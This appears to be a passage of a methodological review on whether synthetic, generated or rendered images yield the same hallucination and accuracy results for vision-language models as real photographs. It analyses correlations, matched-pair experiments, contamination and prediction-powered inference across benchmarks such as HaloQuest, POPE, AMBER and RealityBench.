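HaloQuest's models are very far apart. The best open model, BEiT-3, is 23 points behind GPT-4 on the generated images, and most of the others are much further back. The published scores make it possible to recalculate the correlation for narrower groups:

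| Models included | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| The 13 open models | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| The same without BEiT-3 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(The published figure of 0.97 matches a calculation that also includes four models fine-tuned on HaloQuest.)

About 89% of the covariance between the two sets of scores comes from the gap between the three proprietary models and the thirteen open ones. If the scores within each group had the same spread but were uncorrelated, Pearson's correlation across all sixteen models would still be about 0.88. A correlation in the high 0.90s is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement between the two sets than it seems.

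However, the lower figures don't show that the two sets disagree. Spearman's correlation hardly falls, so the open models rank in much the same order on both. Small samples also limit how high Pearson's correlation can go. A model that gets 15% of 217 questions right has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the open models are often closer together than that. By a rough calculation that treats the sampling errors as independent, two tests of this size that measured exactly the same thing would correlate at only about 0.89 among the last twelve models, which is very close to the observed 0.87.

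The correlation is also a rough estimate. With twelve models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.96, and that assumes the models are independent, although several are two sizes of the same model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to compare benchmarks using at least ten models with a range of performance levels, because correlations from smaller groups depend heavily on which models are included. A wide range makes sense for checking whether two tests are related at all, but someone choosing between two similar models needs the correlation among similar models, which few papers report.

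Even with a correlation of 0.98, predictions for a single model can be far off. A straight line fitted to all sixteen models predicts a score of about 37% for BEiT-3 on the photographs, but the model scored 26.3%. BLIP2 beats MiniGPT4 by 6.6 points on the generated images and loses to it by 4.6 points on the photographs. That reversal may well be chance, since 4.6 points is only ten questions.

HaloQuest's figure is therefore decent evidence that generated images rank these models in roughly the right order. But the models are from 2024 or earlier, and only three of them are strong, which is too few to show how generated images rank strong models.

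### What else differs between HaloQuest's two sets

The generated images and the photographs differ in content as well as in source. Wang and colleagues plotted all the images by their CLIP embeddings, which are numerical summaries that place similar pictures close together. The photographs overlapped with those of VQA v2, a standard question-answering dataset, while the generated pictures occupied a region of their own. They present this as an advantage, because it means that the generated pictures add something new. (CLIP embeddings also reflect artistic style, so some of the separation may be due to how the pictures look and not to what they show.)

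This makes the difference in scores impossible to interpret. BEiT-3 may have done better on the generated images because generators produce clean pictures with one obvious subject, or because the crowdworkers wrote easier questions about them. The correlation is less affected, and if anything, agreement between two sets with different content is slightly stronger evidence than agreement between near-copies, by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning about different methods.

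A bigger problem is that much of the spread between models has little to do with images. On false-premise questions, no open model got more than 28.4% right, while GPT-4 got 64.7%. On visually challenging questions, the best open model got 36.6% and GPT-4 got 46.9%. The strong models differ from the weak ones mostly in how often they reject a bad question or respond that the picture doesn't contain the answer. A model that often does this will do well on both sets even if it interprets generated pictures poorly. This is the shared-method variance described earlier, and separate correlations for each question type would help show how large it is.

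Wang and colleagues tested the three strongest models only on images without people, which left about 350 of the 608 questions, judging by the published percentages. These three models influence the correlation most, but their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

### RealityBench: current models on rendered scenes

A comparison from October 2026 uses current models and more closely related tasks. Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, built eleven scenes from rooftop solar installation and vehicle repair in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Unlike an image generator, Blender draws exactly what the scene file specifies, so the file supplies the answer key. For three of the questions they also had photographs, and they ran 22 models on both versions:

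1. What number does the tape measure show? The rendered version has a tape standing against a solar panel. For the real version, an author photographed a tape held against objects such as monitors, tables and a fence, which gave 133 readings on 84 photographs.
2. Which side of the car is visible? The real version has 117 photographs of damaged vehicles.
3. How severe is the damage (minor, moderate or severe)? The real version has 59 photographs of damaged panels, which an author rated without seeing the models' answers.

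The averages below come from the scores published for each model.

| Question | Average score, rendered | Average score, real | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape reading | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Side of the car | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Severity of damage | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Perrault and colleagues conclude that rankings on the rendered frames transfer to real photographs. All three correlations are clearly above zero but well below HaloQuest's. With 22 models, a Spearman correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Someone who picked a model by its rendered severity score could easily pick the wrong one. For example, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.64 on the rendered frames and 0.36 on the photographs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.37 and 0.56.

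Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The rendered scores for the side of the car seem to come from only 23 frames. On the tape question, four models each got only about one rendered frame right, so the rendered test can't distinguish them, although their scores on the photographs ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 0.04 on the rendered frames and 0.27 on the photographs, but the second score may be too high because 54 of its 133 replies on the photographs hit a length limit and didn't count.

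The severity question has the lowest Pearson and Spearman correlations of the three, but it is more informative than HaloQuest in one respect, because strong models don't dominate it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the best models on the benchmark overall, scored 0.42 on both versions, while the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.70 and 0.59. General ability therefore can't explain the agreement between the two versions. Each model may have the same perceptual weakness on both kinds of image, or it may tend to choose a particular label, such as "moderate", whatever the picture shows.

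The three questions test visual accuracy rather than hallucination, since misreading a tape is different from inventing an object. Another error in RealityBench looks much more like a hallucination. Across 26 models, 75% of answers about upright tape measures in suitable rendered frames described the tape as tilted. But the study has no matching comparison with photographs for that question, so it can't show whether models make the same error on photographs.

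*BYO-Eval* (2025) also tests visual accuracy, by having models count chess pieces in synthetic images and in real reproductions of them. It reports high correlations for most models, but these are correlations within each model, and one of them compares scores grouped by the number of pieces. Larger numbers of pieces are harder to count in any image, so a wide range of difficulty can raise this correlation, just as a wide range of ability raises HaloQuest's.

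### Common-O and the Montreal street scenes

Common-O, the benchmark introduced in *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a hallucination test. It shows models two scenes and a list of objects and asks which objects are in both. About 45% of the 10,500 examples use photographs, and the rest use scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a video game engine. GPT-4o, the best model tested, gave exactly the right list 35% of the time. Models included at least one wrong object in 53% of their answers.

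That last figure counts any object the model lists that isn't in both pictures as a hallucination. This includes a spoon that is only in the first picture, although the model may have seen the spoon correctly and failed to compare the pictures. Most models hallucinated much less when asked about one object in one picture.

The rendered scenes were generally harder than the photographs, the opposite of HaloQuest's result. Ross and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar content, such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck as big as a remote control, may be responsible. The gap was smaller for weaker models, but this could be because a model that gets almost everything wrong on photographs can't score much lower on rendered scenes. The comparison uses the share of exactly correct lists, not the hallucination rate, and Ross and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two sources.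 It is therefore evidence about difficulty, but doesn't establish whether rendered scenes produce the same hallucinations as photographs.

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared 50 photographs of Montreal streets with 50 photorealistic scenes made with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve local residents and seven models described both sets on the same 30 dimensions. Every model agreed slightly less with the residents on the synthetic scenes than on the photographs, but the models' ranking by agreement was the same for both sets.

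Seven models would be very unlikely to rank in the same order on both sets if the two sets were unrelated. But this isn't a hallucination test either, because the form covers overall impressions as well as visible features such as benches and trees, and includes noise levels and temperature, which a still image can only hint at. A lower score can also mean that the residents agreed less with one another about the synthetic scenes, some of which showed idealized plazas with unusually plentiful seating. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (Mushkani, 2026), a later paper on the same data, uses the gap to argue for stating which images in a benchmark are synthetic.

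Models did worse on photographs than on generated images in HaloQuest, but worse on synthetic scenes than on photographs in Common-O and the Montreal study. In RealityBench, which kind of image was harder depended on the question. So there seems to be no general adjustment that would turn an error rate on synthetic images into an estimate for photographs. The ranking of models is more consistent across the two kinds of image, at least when their scores are far apart, but the most direct evidence about hallucination comes from HaloQuest, which tested older models.

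### Whether the real images are realistic

These studies all use photographs as the standard, but their photographs are quite unlike the ones people send to a chatbot. HaloQuest's photographs come from a public collection, and annotators chose them for being unusual. Four machine-learning experts took the photographs for Common-O, which mostly show objects placed against simple backgrounds. An author took the tape-measure pictures for RealityBench. RealityBench's images of damaged vehicles are the closest to images from actual use because they come from real work, although the researchers wrote the questions.

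Image quality is one difference between synthetic and real images. People take photographs in a hurry, in bad light and with half the object out of frame. RealityBench imitates this by simulating a phone camera that misfocuses in 15% of frames and shakes in another 15%. On randomly positioned frames, models scored 0.71 on average when the frame was a suitable view for the task and 0.50 when it wasn't. Every model scored lower on the unsuitable frames, by 0.14 to 0.26. Rendered images from a badly aimed camera may therefore predict errors in use better than well-framed photographs do.

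The questions differ too. VizWiz, a dataset released in 2018, consists of photographs that blind people took with their phones and the questions they asked about them. Many of the photographs are blurred or miss the object, and some of the questions can't be answered from them. These unanswerable questions are naturally occurring versions of HaloQuest's insufficient-context questions. A model that invents an expiry date for a carton whose label is out of frame makes the kind of error that HaloQuest is designed to provoke, and the blind person asking can't easily notice it.

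None of the studies described here links models' scores on synthetic images to the hallucinations users encounter. To do so, a study would need a sample of real users' images and questions, people to check the answers, and enough models of similar ability to make the correlation informative.

Such data is hard to get. Perrault and colleagues point out that companies hold large archives of photographs from field work but restrict access to them. The labels are also poor, since a person working under time pressure, often with help from a vision-language model, may give a single label to a job with thousands of photographs. Low error rates also mean that a study needs more checked answers to tell models apart. If one model hallucinates in 3% of its answers and another in 4%, a study needs more than 5,000 checked answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual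 5% significance level. By comparison, HaloQuest has only 217 questions about photographs.

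## Experiments with the same scene in real and synthetic form

When a synthetic test and a photograph test show different scenes, a gap between their scores may come from the scenes, the questions or the source of the pictures. In *HalluWord* (2026), a dataset of hallucinations from six vision-language models, the models hallucinated in 56.1% of their responses to 750 questions about photographs and in 58.0% of their responses to 750 questions about AI-generated images. The share of hallucinated words, however, was higher for photographs (9.4%) than for generated images (7.9%). The two groups contain different mixes of questions, so neither gap isolates the effect of using generated images.

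Matched pairs avoid this problem because only the image source changes. Researchers can therefore attribute a gap in results to the source, provided that the synthetic copy shows the same things as the real image.

Pairs also keep information about individual images that two separate totals lose. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful this information is for 44 image classifiers, comparing digitally corrupted copies of photographs with new photographs of the same pictures on a screen or in print. A classifier's average confidence in the correct answer across an image's corrupted copies predicted fairly well whether it would fail on the re-photographed version. Under mild conditions, the AUROC was about 0.85 for screens and 0.80 for prints. (AUROC is the chance that an image that goes on to fail ranks as riskier than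 one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing.) When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of a different image of the same class, the figures fell to 0.55 and 0.58, so most of the predictive value came from matching the particular image.

These were classification errors, not hallucinations, and the matching didn't always help. Under the harshest print conditions, even the correctly matched scores had an AUROC of only 0.51.

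Matching also makes the estimate of the gap in error rates more precise, though usually not by much. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the model failed on only the photograph in 12 pairs and on only the synthetic image in another 12. The standard error of that gap is √24/100, or 4.9 percentage points. Two unrelated sets of 100 items with the same accuracy would give a standard error of 5.7 points.

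### Turning benchmark photographs into generated copies

The most direct experiment of this kind on hallucination is by Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* ("AIGC" stands for AI-generated content). They made a generated copy of each photograph in POPE and AMBER, and then asked models the original questions about both versions. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4V writes a detailed caption of the photograph.
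2. GPT-3.5 corrects the caption with the help of human annotations, which cover the objects present, their number and their relations. It also shortens the caption, because the image generator reads only 77 tokens (word pieces).
3. Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws several candidate images from the caption.
4. A segmentation tool lists the objects in each candidate. Candidates with extra or missing objects, compared with the photograph, are out.
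5. From the rest, Gao and colleagues pick an image that has a low DreamSim distance from the photograph and a high CLIP similarity to the annotations. DreamSim estimates how different two pictures look to people, and CLIP measures how well a picture fits a text.

The procedure is careful, but no step checks whether the answer to each question still holds for the new picture. The filters check for the right objects and an overall resemblance, but not for details such as whether the dog is still lying down or the cup still touches the plate.

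### The gaps on POPE

All five models that Gao and colleagues tested on POPE were less accurate on the generated copies, in all three versions of the test. These are the results for two of the versions:

| Model | Random: photographs → copies (% correct) | Adversarial: photographs → copies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 70.0 → 66.7 | 63.4 → 57.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 60.2 → 58.9 | 53.5 → 52.9 |
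| LLaVA-v1 | 62.5 → 60.1 | 53.3 → 52.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.0 → 84.4 | 79.7 → 74.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 86.1 → 78.4 | 82.7 → 75.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the two best models, lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy. LLaVA-v1 and mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to most questions whether the image was real or synthetic, so their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

Gao and colleagues call this a "hallucination bias", but lower accuracy on POPE can also mean that a model overlooks objects that are present. They noticed that models said "yes" less often about the copies. The correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of POPE's questions, so the published accuracy and "yes" rate are enough to separate the two kinds of mistake. The share of correct answers about present objects is the accuracy plus the "yes" rate minus 50 points. For absent objects, the share (the true negative rate) is the accuracy minus the "yes"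 rate plus 50 points.

| Model and version | Present objects: photographs → copies (% correct) | Absent objects: photographs → copies (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 91.2 → 79.5 | 88.8 → 89.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 90.9 → 79.3 | 68.5 → 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 74.1 → 59.5 | 98.0 → 97.3 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 75.0 → 60.4 | 90.5 → 89.5 |

(The same calculation doesn't work for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1, because their published figures for the copies don't fit together. Some of their replies may have been neither "yes" nor "no".)

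So almost all of the loss for the two best models is on objects that are supposed to be present. They hardly became more likely to report absent objects, and LLaVA-1.5 became slightly less likely to. POPE gives almost no evidence that generated copies made these two models hallucinate more, in the sense of object hallucination used here.

The simplest explanation is that some objects from the photographs are missing from the copies or hard to recognize there. The answer key still lists "yes" for them, so a model that correctly answers "no" loses a point. If models treat a missing object like one of POPE's adversarial absent objects, about 19% of the objects would have to be missing to explain the whole loss for LLaVA-1.5, and 22% for Qwen-VL. The similarity of the two figures is some evidence for this explanation. But a fifth of the objects seems like too many to be missing after a filter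 designed to catch such omissions, and some of the loss may come from objects that are present but badly drawn. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and newer generators follow captions better.

### The gaps on AMBER

AMBER provides a better test, since its questions about existence all concern absent objects and its free descriptions show what a model invents without a prompt. Gao and colleagues ran six models on it:

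| Model | Absent objects (% correct) | Attributes (% correct) | Relations (% correct) | Hallucinated share of objects mentioned, CHAIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 10.7 → 10.5 | 54.9 → 54.4 | 57.2 → 57.6 | 22.0 → 23.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13B) | 82.8 → 60.2 | 58.8 → 57.4 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 14.8 → 17.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 17.0 → 17.2 | 56.1 → 54.8 | 60.5 → 58.4 | 22.1 → 22.2 |
| LLaVA-v1 | 16.2 → 5.5 | 66.2 → 61.0 | 52.4 → 61.9 | 11.7 → 14.2 |
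| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.8 → 70.9 | 73.2 → 67.8 | 72.7 → 68.6 | 7.2 → 12.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 82.5 → 87.4 | 81.8 → 70.1 | 71.5 → 55.8 | 6.8 → 10.0 |

The results for absent objects are mixed. MiniGPT-4 (13B) and LLaVA-v1 did much worse on the copies, Qwen-VL did better, and the other three barely changed. Gao and colleagues attribute Qwen-VL's improvement to its habit of answering "no", which is always correct on these questions. This explanation is plausible, but it also raises doubt that the POPE results show extra hallucination.

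On relations, LLaVA-v1 was 9.5 points more accurate on the synthetic copies, while Qwen-VL was 15.7 points less accurate. F1 scores moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, falling by 5.1 points for LLaVA-v1 and rising by a point for Qwen-VL. AMBER's only relation is whether two objects touch, which a generator can easily change without adding or removing anything.

All six models did worse on attributes, which Gao and colleagues identify as the main source of hallucinations in the yes/no questions. The procedure also controls attributes least. For example, if the caption doesn't mention that a door is open and the generator draws it closed, the answer key is wrong.

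The free descriptions are the strongest evidence for the claim that generated images cause hallucinations. The hallucinated share was higher on the synthetic copies for every model, although only by 0.1 points for mPLUG-Owl. It was higher for both short and long descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 also hallucinated more on the copies at every sampling temperature that Gao and colleagues tried (a higher temperature makes the choice of words more random).

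But the models also mentioned fewer of the objects on AMBER's list, with Qwen-VL's coverage, for example, falling from 49.3% to 33.8%. A mismatch between the synthetic copy and the list would both lower coverage and add hallucinations. If the generator draws a stool where the photograph had a chair, a model that reports a stool loses one object from its coverage and gains one hallucination. To find out how much of the gap is real, people would have to look at the copies and mark the answers again.

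### Where the errors occur and what might cause them

Gao and colleagues also looked at where hallucinated objects appear in a description. They tend to come near the beginning when the model describes a photograph, but are spread much more evenly when it describes a generated copy. Gao and colleagues conclude that a synthetic image keeps misleading the model as it writes, so longer descriptions should widen the gap. The gap in the hallucinated share was wider for detailed captions than for brief ones in three of four models. Qwen-VL's grew from 6.7 to 8.5 points, but mPLUG-Owl's shrank from 2.8 to 0.4.

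The different distribution suggests that the errors differ in kind as well as number, but it doesn't rule out a faulty answer key. A model can mention a stool anywhere in a description, so correct mentions that the key marks as wrong would probably be spread fairly evenly too.

As a cause, Gao and colleagues propose the projection layer, which connects the vision encoder to the language model. Their idea is that developers trained this layer on photographs, so it handles generated images slightly differently even when the content is the same. They compared two pairs of models:

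- One version of MiniGPT-4 uses a Q-former, a small network that extracts information from the image with a fixed set of learned queries. Another version doesn't. Without the Q-former, the internal representations of photographs and copies were closer together, and the gap in hallucination was smaller.
- One version of LLaVA has a projection with several layers, and another has a single layer. The gap in AMBER's overall score was 4.35 points with several layers and 6.41 with one.

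This is the right kind of experiment for a claim about causes because it changes the suspected part, but it also changes the language model. In both pairs, one model is built on Vicuna and the other on LLaMA 2, so the difference could come from the language model. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice with different projection layers.

### Fresh photographs as a third set

Contamination could also explain the gap on POPE. If models do unusually well on COCO photographs because they saw them in training, the generated copies measure their ability more accurately.

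Tu, Hu and Sang (2024) interpret their results in *ODE* this way. (Sang is also an author of *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, so the two explanations come from the same group.) They tested models on three sets of images: COCO photographs from POPE, recent photographs from the internet, and images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Models did best on COCO and had similar results on the other two sets. Tu and colleagues conclude that contamination inflated the COCO scores and that generated images are a workable substitute for new photographs.

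Gao and colleagues' design measures only the gap between COCO photographs and generated images, so it can't separate contamination from the effect of the generator. Adding a third set, of fresh photographs with the same content, makes this possible. Suppose a model gets 90% on the COCO photographs, 84% on the fresh photographs and 83% on the generated images. Contamination then accounts for 6 points of the 7-point gap and the generator for 1. If the model instead gets 89% on the fresh photographs, contamination accounts for 1 point and the generator for 6.

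That calculation works only if the three sets have the same content. Tu and colleagues say that the sets follow the same distribution of content, which is weaker than showing the same scenes. The supplement to *ODE* acknowledges that the internet photographs and the generated images don't have identical content and that this could cause some of the difference between their scores. The mismatch could also hide a difference. If the internet photographs were more cluttered, for instance, they would lower the scores and make the generated images look like a good match. COCO photographs also differ from recent "high-quality" internet photographs in age and style, so contamination doesn't account for the whole gap between those two sets.

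The evidence is also thin, since the detailed comparison in the supplement covers only two older models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, on yes/no questions. Both scored slightly lower on the generated images than on the fresh photographs, so the generator had some effect even in this comparison.

Contamination can't easily explain the AMBER results. AMBER's photographs come from outside the usual labelled training sets, yet all six models had a higher hallucinated share on the copies. Some contamination is possible, because the photographs may have been in the web data used to train the vision encoders. Contamination could also only partly explain the POPE results. A model that had memorized a COCO photograph's contents should be better on the original than on the copy at both confirming present objects and rejecting absent ones, but LLaVA-1.5 rejected absent objects just as well on the copies.

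Some of ODE's other results suggest a problem with its answer key. Tu and colleagues also generated images from pairs of concepts, such as a running dog and a frisbee. Of the objects that CogVLM mentioned, 4.0% were counted as hallucinated on AMBER's photographs and 51.9% on ODE's images of common combinations. For LLaVA-1.5, the figures were 7.7% and 38.9%. Tu and colleagues describe the answer key as a complete list of the objects in each image, but it seems much more likely that the list omits things like the grass under the dog than that the models invented half of what they mentioned. The prompts name only two things, so the generator has to fill in the rest of the picture.

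A stronger design would use both COCO photographs and fresh photographs, and pair each photograph with a generated copy. The gap between the fresh photographs and their copies would measure the effect of the generator. Any additional gap between the COCO photographs and their copies would be due to contamination. The same procedure would have to produce both sets of copies so that its mistakes cancel out.

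### Rebuilding chess scenes by hand

*BYO-Eval* avoids contamination by working from synthetic to real. It took 80 scenes with one to eight chess pieces, rendered in Blender, and recreated them with a real board and pieces. It then asked eight models to count the pieces in each version. The scene file gives the correct count for both versions, so there is no uncertainty about missing objects, and the models could not have been trained on the photographs, which did not exist yet.

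When the results were averaged for each number of pieces, the correlations between the two versions were above 0.99 for six of the eight models. The exceptions were two Gemma 3 models, with Pearson correlations of 0.91 for the smaller and 0.75 for the larger. Each correlation is based on only eight points and partly reflects the fact that more pieces are harder to count.

Correlations between individual predictions would be more informative about shared errors. BYO-Eval reports correlations above 0.9 for six of the eight models on the 80 pairs, but it describes them as correlations of predictions in one place and of accuracy in another.

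If it compares whether each answer is right or wrong, 0.9 is very strong evidence. A model that is 80% accurate on both versions would fail on the same items about 18 times out of 20. If it compares the predicted numbers, 0.9 says very little, because the true number of pieces drives both predictions. With one to eight pieces in equal proportions, the true number has a variance of 5.25. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 pieces in each version and are completely independent. The correlation between its predictions would still be

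$$r = \frac{5.25}{5.25 + 0.49} \approx 0.91$$

The scenes are also easy for strong models. In a separate run on rendered boards, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes with up to five pieces, which leaves no errors to compare between real and synthetic versions.

BYO-Eval found one error that looks more like a hallucination than a miscount does. When Llama 4 Scout had to locate a piece on a four-by-four board, it often named rows and columns that the board didn't have, probably because it defaulted to the standard eight-by-eight board. The researchers made real versions of only the counting scenes, so they couldn't check whether Llama 4 Scout makes the same mistake with a real board.

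### Why similar images don't guarantee similar errors

Comparing synthetic images directly with real ones would be a much easier way to validate them than running models on pairs. In ODE, Tu and colleagues made synthetic versions of 1,004 photographs, calculated CLIP features for both sets and plotted them in two dimensions. They interpret the overlap between the two sets as support for using synthetic images in hallucination tests.

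Gao and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt this. They chose copies that were similar to the photographs by both DreamSim and CLIP, and still found substantial gaps. Selecting for similarity did not prevent these gaps, whether they arose because the copies confused the models or because the copies didn't match the answer key.

Similarity scores summarize a whole image, while a question is often about a small part of it. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) uses pairs of images that differ in a detail that changes the correct answer. The average CLIP similarity within these pairs is 0.95, yet people can reliably see the difference. If a question is about a mug, a generated copy without the mug could therefore still pass a CLIP check easily. A two-dimensional plot of the features is an even weaker check, because it discards most of their information and shows only that the real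 and synthetic images overlap as groups, not that each copy is close to its own photograph.

Judging realism doesn't solve this either. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used six tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from cars. Three vision-language models then judged whether each result looked convincing and kept the original scene. Ruck and colleagues also measured how close the edited images were to real bad-weather photographs in CLIP's feature space.

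OpenAI's image editor produced the images closest to the real photographs as measured by CLIP, but the judges preferred the editors from Alibaba (Qwen) and Google (Gemini). The judges accepted 94.8% of Qwen's images and 85.8% of OpenAI's. They also accepted slightly more of Qwen's snow scenes (92.5%) than of real photographs of snow (91.7%), possibly because the edited snow was heavier and more obvious.

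The reasons for rejection are more worrying for hallucination tests. The judges nearly always rejected images from simple rule-based software because the weather looked fake. A changed scene was the only complaint in 74% of rejections for OpenAI's images and 67% for Qwen's. The judges rejected few of these editors' images overall, but if a parked car disappears from a convincing picture, the answer key becomes wrong, which makes the picture worse for a hallucination test than an ugly one that still shows the car.

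Ruck and colleagues didn't test whether any model makes the same errors on the edited images as in real weather. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test, and their results suggest that synthetic images can help predict real failures without looking like the real images. They compared two sets of 18 altered copies, one with digital corruptions and the other with milder changes such as shifts in geometry and brightness. If researchers could re-photograph only the riskiest 20% of images, the corruptions would find 67% of the failures on screens and 45% on prints, compared with 60% and 37% for the milder changes. The two sets also differ in how strongly they affect the classifiers, so this doesn't show that corruption itself is better.

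Similarity checks are still useful for throwing out bad copies. They just can't replace running the model on both versions and comparing its errors.

### Using a few pairs to correct a large synthetic test

Even an imperfect synthetic test can help estimate how often a model hallucinates on real images. Researchers can test the model on a small set of matched pairs and a much larger set of synthetic images, then use the pairs to correct the synthetic result.

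Suppose there are n pairs and N additional synthetic images. Let Y be 1 if the model hallucinates on a photograph and 0 if it doesn't, and let f be the same for the synthetic version. The corrected estimate of the hallucination rate on photographs is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here Ȳₙ is the rate on the n photographs, f̄ₙ is the rate on their synthetic versions, f̄_N is the rate on the additional synthetic images, and λ is the weight given to the synthetic results.

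Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of 200 photographs, on 30% of their synthetic versions and on 33% of 10,000 additional synthetic images. The synthetic versions of the 200 scenes were a little easier than average, so the 200 photographs probably were too, and the estimate should go up. If the correlation ρ between Y and f is 0.5, the best weight is about 0.43, and the corrected estimate is 20% + 0.43 × 3 points, or 21.3%. The model's higher hallucination rate on synthetic images in general doesn't affect the estimate, because it raises both synthetic averages and cancels out.

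The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n} + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1n\right) - \frac{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}$$

This is a quadratic in λ, and it is smallest at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\sigma_f^2}\cdot\frac{N}{N+n}$$

Putting this value back into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{N+n}\right)$$

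The first factor is the variance from the photographs alone, so the term in brackets is the benefit from the synthetic images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, prove the same result for robots and self-driving cars tested both in simulation and in reality. Dividing n by the term in brackets gives the number of photographs that would be equally precise without any synthetic images. With 200 pairs and 10,000 additional synthetic images, the results are:

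| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 537 |
| 0.9 | 971 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 10,000 synthetic images are worth 19 photographs. Generating more would hardly help, since even an unlimited number, together with the real photographs, would be worth only 220. At 0.8, the 10,000 images are worth 337 photographs, which could save a lot of work. Telling a hallucination rate of 3% from one of 4% takes about 5,000 checked answers per model. With a correlation of 0.8, unlimited synthetic images would reduce that to about 1,900.

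High correlations are hard to get if the synthetic test is much harder than the real one. If a model hallucinates on 5% of photographs and 30% of their synthetic versions, ρ can't be above 0.35, even if every failure on a photograph also occurs on its synthetic version. (The difference in error rates also limits kappa, which equals ρ when the two rates are equal.) With ρ at 0.35, the 200 pairs would be worth at most 227 photographs. A test that provokes as many hallucinations as possible is therefore a poor choice for this purpose.

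### How this differs from prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) describes the standard setting, in which a researcher has many real examples but can get expert labels for only a few. A machine-learning model predicts the rest, and the expert labels correct the bias in the predictions. The paper's rule of thumb is that the method reduces the number of labels needed by a share of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the expert labels, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number.

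In that setting, the predictions are about the real examples themselves. In a synthetic test, the large set contains no real images, and the "prediction" is the model's result on a different image. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same situation for robots tested on real objects and in simulation. It treats building the simulated scene as part of the prediction. The mathematics then still works only if the additional simulated scenes are versions of real scenes from the same population as the pairs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for robots that handle small objects.

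This condition is hard to meet in hallucination tests. The additional 10,000 images would have to be copies of 10,000 ordinary photographs, made in the same way as the copies in the pairs. Pictures from a gallery or from randomly combined prompts wouldn't qualify. In the example with a weight of 0.43, additional images that were 10 points harder for some unrelated reason would raise the estimate by 4.3 points. This error is larger than the estimate's standard error of about 2.5 points and can't be detected from the formula.

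The condition also makes it unclear why anyone would copy 10,000 photographs instead of testing the model on them. If the only problem is the cost of checking the answers, ordinary prediction-powered inference is better. An automatic grader can mark the model's answers on the real photographs, and people can check a few hundred of those answers. Synthetic copies make more sense if, for example, the photographs are private and researchers can use descriptions of them but not the images.

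With 60 paired trials and correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, Badithela and colleagues found that simulation saved 20% to 25% of the real trials, whereas the formula predicts a saving of a third to a half. The saving was smaller partly because they used wider confidence intervals, which hold for small samples without assuming a normal distribution. They also gave the simulation full weight instead of choosing the best λ. In another experiment with the same robot and software, the correlation was about −0.05 and the simulation didn't help at all. The only change was that they left out the hardest of the four starting positions.

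Researchers therefore have to measure ρ for each model and type of question rather than take it from an earlier study. To compare two models, they need the correlation for the difference between the models, which can be much lower or higher than the correlation for either model alone. None of the hallucination experiments described here reports ρ, but researchers could calculate it from Gao and colleagues' data because each model answered the same questions about each photograph and its copy.

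## Experiments that change who or what made the test items

Gao and colleagues made all their synthetic copies of photographs with one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the gaps they found may be specific to that generator. Researchers can test this by having a different generator, or a person, make the items while keeping the models and questions the same. If the scores change, they depend partly on who or what made the items.

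A new maker can change scores in two ways. Suppose model m answers items from maker g, and its score is the sum of four parts:

$$y_{mg} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_g + \gamma_{mg}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's ability, β is how easy the maker's items are for all models, and γ is the effect specific to that pairing of model and maker. If makers differ only in β, error rates shift but the ranking of models stays the same. Differences in γ can change the ranking, and they are most likely when a model helped make its own test.

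### An older and a newer image generator

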